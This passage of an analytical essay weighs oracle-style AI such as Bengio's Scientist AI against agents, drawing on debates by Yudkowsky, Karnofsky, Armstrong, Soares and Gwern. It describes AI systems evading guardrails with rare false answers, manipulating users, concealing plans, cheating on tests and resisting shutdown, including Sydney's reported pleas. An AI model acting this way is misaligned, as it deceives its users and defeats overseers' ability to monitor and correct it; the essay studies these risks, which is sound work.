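Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be safe only if the guardrail worked over a long series of answers. Suppose each answer adds 0.05 to the log-odds of some harm, and these increases add up. Every answer passes a threshold of 0.1, yet a hundred of them multiply the odds of the harm by e⁵, or about 150. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that this doesn't happen. If it doesn't happen, they can also use a simpler result, which doesn't involve C_bad and says that with enough computing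 power the predictor approaches the posterior and inherits its safety. This result is less helpful for a predictor whose training has to end at some point.

### What the proof leaves out

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve, but they leave a finished algorithm for later. Contextualisation could be difficult even for Zelmiran. Somebody has to determine whether the trial's monthly counts are measurements or only the company's report of measurements, and a fabricated spreadsheet looks much like a real one. If fabricated counts are entered as fact, the predictor will treat them as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking the quality of the data.

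The predictor also has to learn what it means for a statement to be true in areas where it has seen hardly any facts. Mathematics has many proven results, but records about history or psychology almost all show only what people said. The predictor might then learn to treat "X is true" as meaning something closer to "respectable sources would say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to favor real facts because one fact can explain many records. They present this as an assumption for others to test, for example by checking whether the predictor's answers stay the same when testers paraphrase or translate a question.

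The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes. If nobody has recorded that Zelmiran damages the liver, an honest predictor may call it safe. The theorem's measure of danger is based on the posterior, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. The theorem also assumes that nobody has picked the data or the prior to steer the answers.

It doesn't cover misuse either. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. One reader of a summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, hoped that people would ask a mildly superhuman Scientist AI whether their plans for a more powerful system would end in disaster. Another replied that many wouldn't ask, and that others would go ahead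 despite an 88.5 per cent chance of disaster because they feared that somebody more reckless would build it first.

The theorem covers a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a predictor stays safe when it interacts with other predictors or when someone builds an agent on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

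### Accidental goals and unspoken beliefs

A network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a part that pursues its own goal and predicts well most of the time because doing so serves that goal. Consequence-invariant training would not reward the goal, but might not remove it either.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound holds wherever the goal comes from. An inner optimiser aiming to cause serious harm would still have to get many bad answers past the guardrail, and each would pull the predictor away from the posterior and worsen its score. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. This reply is only as strong as the estimates of R_shell and C_bad. An inner optimiser could be the common cause of thousands of coordinated mistakes, and if it gave false answers only on rare and important questions,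 the predictor's score might barely worsen.

A related problem is that a system may have beliefs it doesn't report. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, called the challenge of finding out what these beliefs are "eliciting latent knowledge". A network might represent internally that Zelmiran damages the liver and still answer that it is safe, because that is what the people in its training data would say. Developers can't easily train this away, since they would need to know the right answers themselves.

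Scientist AI does better here than a system that only imitates text. Its hidden variables are sentences in ordinary language, so a user can ask about them directly, using the form reserved for facts. The Explainer's output must also include the hidden variables it relies on. If an explanation depends on somebody's secret plan, Bengio and colleagues expect it to include the plan, so people can find it.

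They admit that this solves only part of the problem. A network may have beliefs that no sentence captures, and these would never appear in an explanation. In the worst case, it could give sensible explanations while such beliefs shaped its answers about safety. They again appeal to the bound to argue that this would be rare. Two of the most serious objections to the design therefore depend on the same two numbers, which nobody has measured.

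### Whether a predictor has to experiment

In the interview, Wiblin raised the old worry that an oracle that can only read will learn more slowly than a system that can run experiments. He added that a system trained on text might also be clumsy at practical tasks such as navigating a web page.

Bengio answered that choosing an experiment is also a prediction problem. An experiment's value is its expected information gain, the amount its result is expected to reduce uncertainty. If Zelmiran has a 60 per cent chance of working, the uncertainty about whether it works is about 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A trial certain to settle the question would gain all 0.97 bits, while a survey of satisfied customers would gain nothing if its result would be favourable whether or not Zelmiran worked. The predictor can estimate both figures, and the guardrail can reject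 a trial that would endanger its patients.

To teach the predictor practical skills, Bengio would train it on records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could learn which button books a train ticket without pressing any buttons itself. It would need retraining to absorb new observations, but he expects it to benefit from companies' current work on models that keep learning.

The paper allows the scaffold to search the web, run simulations and call other tools, as long as it uses the results only as evidence for the question at hand. Training the predictor itself on the results of its own actions would break the rule on consequences, and the theorem would no longer apply. So Scientist AI can gather data, but the system that gathers it is partly an agent, and the 2026 paper doesn't establish that such a system is safe. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could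 cover a full agent built from the predictor. In July, LawZero still described such agents as current research.

### Whether it will arrive in time

By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio hoped that governments would soon raise the total to hundreds of millions. Wiblin estimates that a version of Scientist AI that could match the leading models would cost billions. He also reports the criticism that those models are improving so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

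Bengio replies that Scientist AI requires very little change to current methods. It can use the same kinds of neural network as today's models, the same method of adjusting them and almost the same raw text. Only the data processing and the training objective are new. He also wants the plan to produce something useful even if time runs out before it is finished. A rough predictor would come first, as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and stronger versions would follow. If the first version reduced the danger even somewhat, there would be more time to develop the later ones.

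The theorem's guarantee requires training the predictor from scratch. LawZero could save time and a great deal of money by adapting an existing language model, but Bengio accepts that this would lose the guarantee. He said that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but warned in the same interview that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. A guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of computing.

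Wiblin also put to Bengio the reasoning of researchers who prefer to patch existing systems. If patches cut the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, even a perfect alternative could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that people should do both, and that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. This is a good reason to fund Scientist AI, but it doesn't make the system any more likely to be ready in time.

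LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would adapt existing models with openly available weights and measure whether they became more honest without losing ability. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. The announcement gave no results, and a search in October 2026 found no trained prototype and no experimental results from one.

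## The case that a capable oracle turns into an agent

Critics of oracles were arguing long before LawZero existed that a capable enough question-answering system will end up as an agent. Some expect the system itself to have goals. Others expect that even a system without goals will output plans that contain agency, such as a plan whose first step is to build an AI agent. Still others expect people to turn the system into an agent because agents are more useful. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. Better training might prevent hidden goals, for example, but it wouldn't stop a customer from wrapping a harmless predictor in a loop that acts on its answers.

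### How a planning oracle finds its plan

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky asked how each part of Karnofsky's short program would work. He called four parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they work. The four were a part that understands what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a function that explains the result to the user.

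Karnofsky's program goes through every possible action and keeps the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps can't check every route. Route planners use heuristics, and some of the fastest planners guarantee only that their route is within a known margin of the shortest.

Harder problems depend much more on shortcuts. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by working out the puzzle's deep structure and inventing new software to exploit it. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle able to outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

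The oracle's plan therefore depends on how it searches for plans as well as how it scores them, so a user who has approved the scoring rule has approved only part of what determines the answer.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that software developers deal with this all the time. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but he could get what he needed from its route display. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good ways to find out. Neither gave evidence that settled the point, and Karnofsky later became much less confident that people could see how an AI reaches its conclusions.

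Yudkowsky wrote that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right design, but that building one safely would take almost the same expertise as building a safe agent. He did not claim that every oracle is actually an agent.

### Informing people without persuading them

Yudkowsky's most important objection concerns the step where the oracle reports its plan. Suppose an oracle says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. After a dozen answers taken on faith, the designers might start rewarding the oracle for plans that people can understand, and Yudkowsky thought this would lead to other problems.

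He borrowed an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle replies that he will certainly die soon. In despair, the patient ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The prediction also came true, so a rule that rewards accurate beliefs wouldn't penalise the answer. Under a rule that rewards only good outcomes, the oracle might tell the patient something false to get him to do what it scores as best. And if the rule rewards the patient's happiness, the oracle has a reason to talk him into taking drugs.

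Karnofsky got around all three rules by keeping the display fixed, as in his original program, and adding a second fixed procedure that answers questions about the plan's effects. If the plan looked destructive, the user would change the scoring and run the program again.

Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan. Every action has countless effects, so an explanation has to leave out nearly all of them, and choosing what to leave out requires some idea of what the listener cares about. Suppose two plans would both rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program without the information that music matters to people might describe both plans in the same words. He suspected that people reason about the effects of their words whenever they talk, even when it doesn't feel that way. He wrote that an oracle that explained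 its plans without such reasoning was "not unthinkable" but would be hard to build.

This argument supports the claim that the system has a goal, at least in the part that writes the explanation. The goal could be modest. A translator chooses words so that readers will understand them, without caring whether they follow the text's advice. An oracle could do the same if its designers managed to reward understanding without also rewarding what people do next. Scientist AI avoids much of the difficulty by returning a probability for a statement the user supplies, but the user then has to think to ask about the music.

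#### Plans that nobody would interrupt

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. He thought a superintelligent tool's best plan would probably be a series of tasks, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People would have to judge the plan by the tool's summary, so he thought the ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem.

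Suppose the designers count a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was good. A plan to lobotomise everybody could then appear on the list as "cure all humans", since the lobotomised people would agree. The designers also cannot show people several summaries and ask which is best, because nobody knows which plan each summary really describes. They could train the tool on toy problems and spot-check the results, but Armstrong considered this weak protection when a plan affects humanity's whole future.

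He also argued that a tool would favour plans that people wouldn't interrupt. If a plan involved killing everyone one at a time, people would notice after the first few deaths and stop carrying it out, so the plan would fail and the tool wouldn't propose it. Any plan at the top of the list would be one that people didn't want to stop, at least until it was too late.

Whether this happens depends on what the tool predicts. Suppose a harmful plan scores 100 if people complete every step, but there is a 98 per cent chance that they will stop early and get nothing. If the tool scores plans by what would really happen, this plan gets 2 points and loses to a more seductive plan. If the tool assumes that people will complete every step, the plan keeps its 100 points and appears at the top, where the user can see and reject it. Some readers of Armstrong's post defended tools by arguing that a tool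 only has to report correctly which plans score highest. Drexler's rule for scoring advice relies on the same assumption.

Armstrong had already pointed out that if a tool assumes people will follow a plan when its own model predicts they won't, it is reasoning about a situation it expects never to occur. He said nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do this. If nobody will follow a plan, the tool could also describe it in any way at all, because events would never prove the description wrong. He judged a tool only slightly safer than an unrestricted agent and thought oracles were the more sensible option to study.

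### When the best plan uses the AI itself

Armstrong returned to the subject in July 2014 with *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey. His premise is that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the user's resources. These include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the user owns.

Suppose a foundation with a laboratory and £50 million asks a tool for the plan most likely to cure a rare muscle disease within ten years. The tool compares three plans, with invented figures:

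| Plan | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's scientists choose every experiment | 30% |
| The scientists ask the tool what to try after each result | 55% |
| The tool controls the robots and the budget, and chooses the experiments itself | 70% |

The foundation asked for the plan with the best chance of a cure, so the tool reports the one that puts the tool itself in charge. To do this, it only has to count itself among the available resources and correctly predict that an agent would do better. It doesn't need a goal of its own. The argument therefore supports the claim that a system built to answer questions outputs plans that call for an agent.

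A tool that suggests a plan and then stops can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop wouldn't create an agent to continue the job, because that would disobey the instruction. This is a fair point about the tool's own behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the plans the tool suggests.

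The simplest safeguard is for the foundation to read the list and choose another plan. This works if the conversion is written out as plainly as in the table. Armstrong warned that the conversion might instead be a side effect of something complicated, or that the plan might copy the AI's software into another system. A plan could also lead people to consult the tool and follow its advice so often that the tool was in effect making the decisions. The second plan in the table could have this effect without anyone deciding that it should.

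Anyone writing a rule against plans that use the AI would have to define which of these arrangements count. In the example, the strictest version lowers the chance of a cure from 70 per cent to 30. A foundation that hears from patients every day might decide not to apply it, and people would then be knowingly turning the tool into an agent.

Armstrong adds that the tool might be motivated to hide the conversion, depending on how its designers had programmed its preferences. Ranking a plan first doesn't give the tool a reason to disguise it. The tool would have one only if its score depended on whether people accept the plan. So the word "want" in the title is stronger than the main argument supports. The discussion under the post didn't settle how far a toy example like this applies to real systems.

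### The goals inside a search

Yudkowsky's earlier objection in *Dreams of Friendliness* was that a system needs goals even to decide how to think. This leads to an argument about what happens before the user sees any answer. Bostrom makes a version of that argument in *Superintelligence*, claiming that a powerful enough search for solutions comes close to being a goal in its own right.

The premise is that a hard question has far too many possible answers to check one by one, so a system has to decide which to examine, which calculations to run first and when to give up on an approach. To predict whether a drug will work, for example, it might first work out the shape of a protein, and look for a faster way to do that. Each of these steps is a small goal that serves a larger one. If the search also considers ways to improve itself, getting more computing power and avoiding interruption will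 look useful for almost any question, which makes both instrumental goals. This argument supports the claim that the system has goals, though a person who checks the answers might never notice them.

However, a system that pursues a goal within a calculation need not pursue goals in the world outside it. A chess engine may plan to give up its queen to win, but it doesn't plan to secure its electricity supply, because its search covers only chess moves.

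A reader of *Tools versus agents* described a more demanding case. A mathematical oracle receives some axioms and a statement, and must prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible. It has access to its own source code and can write and run any program in a simulated computer. After each problem, its operators restore it to its original state. This system plans, pursues a goal, and can even redesign itself. But it has no information about people or the physical world, so it has no basis for a plan that involves them.

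Another reader pointed out that restricting what an oracle knows also makes it less useful. An oracle that knows only axioms can produce only mathematics. With some physics it could help engineers, and with detailed knowledge of the Earth and its people it could answer the questions that matter most, but it might then be very dangerous. The search argument is therefore strongest for an oracle that people consult about things like economic policy.

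Even then, an oracle could know a great deal about people and still have a narrow task, like Drexler's translator. That is reassuring if a designer writes the search procedure by hand and can limit it to steps in a calculation. It is much less reassuring for a neural network, because training determines what goes on inside it, and whether training produces goals has to be tested by experiment.

### Oracles with a record to protect

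*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists several problems that Bostrom identified with oracles. One is that an oracle's understanding of a word such as "resources" can change as it learns, so a rule that uses the word may stop doing what its designers meant. Suppose the designers forbid an oracle to use any computing resources beyond its own processors, and it learned early on that "computing resources" means machines. Later it realises that a person with a pencil can do sums too. If its rule still covers only machines, the oracle could give its users a great deal of arithmetic to do without breaking the rule. If its concept has widened to include people, the rule might stop it from asking a user to check a figure.

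An oracle might also steer its users towards easy questions. Suppose a medical oracle aims for the highest possible share of correct answers, and gets 99 per cent of routine questions right but only 60 per cent of difficult ones. If a fifth of the questions are difficult, its overall score is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60, or about 91 per cent. If its answers to difficult questions were tediously long, even when correct, doctors might stop asking them. The oracle's score would then rise to 99 per cent, although doctors would be getting less help from it.

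Bostrom's list also includes an oracle that makes the world simpler or more controlled so that it is easier to predict. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, repeat these concerns in *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond human level. They describe an oracle in a persistent world as an agent whose only actions are text. They write that even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to control events and to manipulate users into asking more predictable questions.

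An oracle that tries to do well on future questions can gain by influencing what those questions are. LawZero's rule against rewarding consequences is meant to remove that incentive. The arguments about easy questions and a more predictable world show how a harmless-sounding goal could go wrong, but not that every capable oracle will acquire such a goal.

### Long tasks and wanting things

Nate Soares made a more general argument in a November 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was replying to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and that not wanting much and being bad at long projects were more or less the same fact.

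He defines "wanting" by behaviour alone. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

Long projects in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that finishes one has to keep adjusting its plans to reach the same target. Soares wrote that it would be at least "an extreme surprise" if AI became good at such projects without showing more of this behaviour. He added that the target might not be the one its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by making them want things like good meals and friends, and people later invented birth control.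 By the same reasoning, a system trained to finish projects might pursue something that was only correlated with success in training. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

Critics of the post distinguished the ability to plan for an outcome from a lasting desire for it. A system that can say which action would produce the most of X can usually do the same for Y. If people can change its target by changing the question, it doesn't have the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous, the kind people can't detect or redirect. Soares's defenders replied that a system that wants whatever its user asks for still wants something, and that controlling it is a separate problem. Part of this disagreement is about what "want" means, but the critics are right that Soares's definition doesn't by itself show that an AI would resist its users.

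#### Why an oracle can't write the whole plan in advance

Soares has also explained why he doesn't expect an oracle to get around this by writing down a complete plan for people to follow. Suppose a research project involves 20 experiments, each with five possible results, and the best next step always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover 5²⁰ sequences of results, about 95 trillion, which is more than any oracle could write or any person could read.

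Soares concludes that an oracle faced with such a project can respond in only a few ways. It can fail to find a plan or run out of time and memory. It can recommend running an AI that makes decisions as the results come in, a conclusion Armstrong reaches by a different argument. Or it can ask people to report each result and then tell them what to do next. People would call this last system an oracle, but he thinks the name would falsely reassure them, because it would be steering the project through its advice.

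The reply is that people can ask again after each experiment, which takes 20 answers rather than 95 trillion. The people and the oracle together would then pursue a long-term goal, but the oracle itself might not. One critic imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews the AI's work every hour and rates how promising each action looks. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to propose steps that look promising to the reviewer. It would have much less reason to care what happens in the sixth month, and so less reason to hide something until then.

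This is a good reply if a reviewer can recognise a promising step. An AI limited to such steps might perform worse than one trained on final results, and the critic admitted that it was unclear how much worse. The two sides also had no agreed way to test who was right. One critic predicted that AI would soon write competitive novels while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, but couldn't define "tool-like" in a way that Soares was likely to accept.

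A later review of Soares's post accepted its main point but called it obvious, and described three ways things could still go well. An AI might want to finish its task but want to act with integrity even more. Its desire to finish might be built so that betraying people never looks attractive. Or people could decline to build systems that carry out long projects on their own, and keep using oracles while humans make the decisions.

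### Building the agent on purpose

Declining may be difficult, because people disagree about whether it's a problem that a model doesn't pursue long projects by itself. According to the same review, this relieves people who worry about AI, but people who want an AI that can found and run a company see it as a fault to fix. Fixing it would also remove what reassured the people who worry.

Yudkowsky had made a related point about ordinary software in his 2012 reply. Karnofsky expected AI to make suggestions because so much software does, but Yudkowsky thought that people mostly notice the programs that talk to them. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without consulting the driver. Developers generally keep a person in the loop only when human advice is worth the trouble of getting it. This is evidence that people will turn oracles into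 agents, even oracles that have no goals.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines two of the claims. It argues that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so they can't make a system docile just by wishing, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. This applies Soares's claim about wanting to training. The page also makes a claim about people, that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users and investors want them. Its examples of AI systems taking the initiative, such as a model that cheated on programming tests, are weak evidence about a system trained only to answer, because the models were carrying out tasks.

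Genewein and colleagues accept that high intelligence without agency is possible in theory, whether in an oracle, in Scientist AI or in a "myopic" system that considers only immediate rewards. A myopic system might avoid seeking resources or protecting itself, at least to some degree. But human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to let AI systems work with less of it, and the researchers expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. Co-author Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a general agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about in 2012. Fourteen years later, he and his colleagues consider it more likely that people will build an agent because it is more useful, and they don't claim that a capable oracle must turn into one by itself.

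## Why answering systems may be built first and why agents may displace them

Even if agents are more useful, the first general AI products to reach a mass market were chatbots, which only answer questions. Two forecasts, which can both be right, together explain this. The first is that answering systems will come first because they are cheaper to train and easier to sell, and their errors matter less. The second is that agents will later take over much of their work because agents are faster and can learn more. Similarly, satellite navigation reached ordinary drivers long before self-driving cars did, and few people will need it once cars drive themselves.

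The forecasts are also compatible because reinforcement learning, which companies use to turn language models into agents, works poorly on an untrained model and well on one already trained to predict text.

### A signal at every word

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predictive training uses text that already exists and corrects the model at every token. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Peru is" and gives "Lima" a probability of one in four. Seeing that the next word is "Lima" then gives it −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of information, as much as two tosses of a fair coin.

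Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than predictive training does. The model may write thousands of tokens while working on a problem, and then learn only whether it succeeded. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the difference. Early in predictive training, a token can provide up to 16 bits of information, because GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens to choose from. For most of the training the figure is nearer 3 bits, since the model can already guess much of what comes next. Ord's example for reinforcement learning is DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so it would have received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that long computer tasks take a million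 tokens per attempt. He concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Even one bit per attempt is the best case. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits,

which equals 1 when *p* is one half but only about 0.01 when *p* is one in a thousand. A model with random settings that tried to book the train to Lyon would print gibberish every time. It would never get a ticket, so it would have no success to learn from. After predictive training the same model might succeed now and then, and reinforcement learning could start.

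Ord warns against reading too much into his figures, because they are upper limits on what a model could learn. Developers can also give partial marks for partial success. A bit of information about whether the task succeeded is nearly always useful, whereas much of the text on the internet hardly matters, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds a reply on that last concession. It tries to explain why, despite Ord's figures, reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which predictive training almost never does. The essay's explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. As evidence, it points out that training a model to predict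 the text of its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though this gives a signal at every token. The essay is explicitly speculative and reports no new experiments.

The two writers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go, but they agree that predictive training comes first. The 2026 essay says that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way from where predictive training left it, and could not teach it language from scratch. Companies therefore now add a stage between the two, called "mid-training", in which the model predicts text that resembles an agent's work, so that a larger share of its attempts succeed once reinforcement learning starts.

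Predictive training also gives a model breadth. Ord recalls that DeepMind's game-playing system was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses against a child. A model trained to predict the internet's text picks up something about fashion, particle physics and the Ming dynasty, whether or not its makers had those subjects in mind. A chatbot needs that breadth because its users may ask about anything.

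### Access, blame and reliability

Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to rearrange its appointments. With a chatbot, a clerk can type in a question and read the reply on the first day. An agent needs a login to the booking system and permission to write to patients, and its actions have to be logged. The hospital's lawyers and IT department will want to review the contract.

Sellers may also get less of the blame for mistakes if their system only gives advice. If the clerk follows bad advice and cancels 400 appointments, the hospital made the decision. If the agent cancels them by itself, the hospital will probably blame the seller. Sellers of advice can also face legal claims, but they have some protection because a person reads the advice and chooses to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption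 of agents. He also mentions failures that strike many systems at once, such as an attack on a whole fleet of drones. Similarly, one faulty update could make the same agent cancel appointments in 500 hospitals overnight.

An agent also has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent a step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A chatbot that is right 99 per cent of the time is much more useful than an agent with the same success rate per step, because a person reads each answer and may discard a bad one before asking the next question.

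Both assumptions behind the 37 per cent can fail. An agent that notices a failed payment can try again. If it repairs nine errors in ten, a step with a 99 per cent success rate effectively has a 99.9 per cent success rate. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may get most steps wrong in one run and hardly any in the next, so more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts.

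Still, high reliability takes a lot of training. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99 per cent, and that a model gets little information from tasks it can already do. By the formula above, a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time gets 0.08 bits from each attempt, about a twelfth of what it would get from tasks it fails half the time.

#### The price of a long attempt

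Long attempts cost money each time a customer makes one, as well as in training. A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning with giving it more computation on each question. Ord used OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on a mathematics test. A hundred times more computation per question raised the score from about 20 per cent to 80, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times more training to match the larger gain. Ord expects most further progress of this kind to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for.

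If he is right, agents might remain a luxury. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives reasons for doubt. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can make the slope much steeper. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is also falling by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a job that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that tests of this kind overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in other work. Even so, the evidence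 suggests that once an agent can do a job, high cost delays its arrival on the market by a few years at most.

### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2025 and 2026

The order in which the main products were released fits the forecast that answering systems come first. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a predictor that continued whatever text a user gave it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and answered questions, after comparatively little reinforcement learning on people's preferences. OpenAI then used much more reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason through problems, and from 2025 companies sold agents that could write and test software or operate a web browser. Ord dates the era of ever-larger predictive training to 2018–2023 and the shift to reinforcement learning to the years after.

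The forecast that answering systems will come first holds only for general systems. DeepMind's Atari and Go programs were agents that learned from rewards, and they came years before GPT-3. They only had to play games, and they could practice in simulations where failure had almost no consequences.

The main obstacle to agents in 2023 seems to have been what the models could do. That spring, months after ChatGPT appeared, hobbyists built AutoGPT, a free scaffold that runs GPT-4 in a loop. Its users gave it whatever access they liked, so neither liability nor a cautious computer department stood in the way, but GPT-4 was still a poor agent. Researchers who tested whether it could act by itself that year had to coax it into taking fairly obvious steps, according to a participant in the discussion described below. Companies have since been training models to do better at this. By 2025, in tests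 by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can finish, o3 could complete about half of the tasks that took skilled people an hour and a half.

### Who predicted better, Karnofsky or his critics

In April 2023, West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the predictions of 2012. Karnofsky had expected general AI to be a tool by default, and Yudkowsky and later Gwern had disagreed.

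JP Addison thought both sides of the debate over tools and agents were "fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for far more things than supporters of tools had expected, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought such general ability would require agency. He gave Karnofsky more credit after rereading him, because Karnofsky had mostly argued that general AI need not be an agent, and that seemed to describe the world of 2023. Addison still expected agents to arrive.

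A commenter called Habryka questioned whether systems that imitate people were so passive, noting that "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's chatbot, had tried to persuade many users to stop anyone from shutting it down. Addison replied that such a system was agentic compared with a rock, but much less so than he would have expected from an AI able to pass a law school entrance test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thought that events were already heading towards the agents that Yudkowsky's institute had warned about. In April 2023 he said he would count himself as very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't carry out long series of actions on their own and couldn't learn as they went, and if this wasn't because people had agreed to hold agents back. The agents of 2025 already settled the test in his favour, because they can carry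 out long series of actions. But the test was easy to pass, since Kokotajlo would lose only if every one of those conditions held.

Another commenter, RobertM, thought the distinction was almost irrelevant to safety. He argued that the most useful answers are plans that steer the future towards a narrow target, so a system good enough to produce them is dangerous whether or not it can act. He added that if its makers don't give it the means to act, people on the internet quickly will, as happened with AutoGPT within weeks of GPT-4's release. His point about plans repeats the argument about planning oracles, and it applies better to a system that searches for plans than to one that estimates probabilities.

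A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was proving right in the end because companies were turning predictors into agents as fast as they could. Later events have supported that judgment. Karnofsky was right about the form in which general AI would first reach the public, but wrong to imagine that it would be a program whose scores for each option people could read.

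Because predictors came first, the agents built from them understand ordinary instructions better than the agents that people worried about in 2012. Neither side had foreseen this, but other readers of the same copy noticed it. Soares had once used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, to show how hard it is to give a general AI even a simple goal. One reader argued that a robot run by a language model would just fill the cauldron and stop, and another explained that the model has learned from human writing what people mean by such a request. Understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee following it, however, and a third reader warned that such a system could also learn deception from the stories it has read.

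### The human bottleneck

Gwern wrote much of his essay before GPT-3 existed. He doesn't deny that agents could be dangerous, but he argues that people can't rely on tools as a solution, because anyone who uses agents will outcompete those who use only tools.

His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 10 of which a person spends on review. If AI makes the other 50 minutes' work *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

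60 / (10 + 50/*k*)

times faster. When *k* is 50, the job takes 11 minutes and the gain is about 5.5 times. However fast the AI becomes, the gain can never exceed 6, because the review still takes 10 minutes. Without the review, the job would take one minute and the gain would be 60 times. The better the AI gets, the more the reviewer costs in lost speed. Gwern adds that a company might then accept an AI that is worse in other respects, as long as it can work alone.

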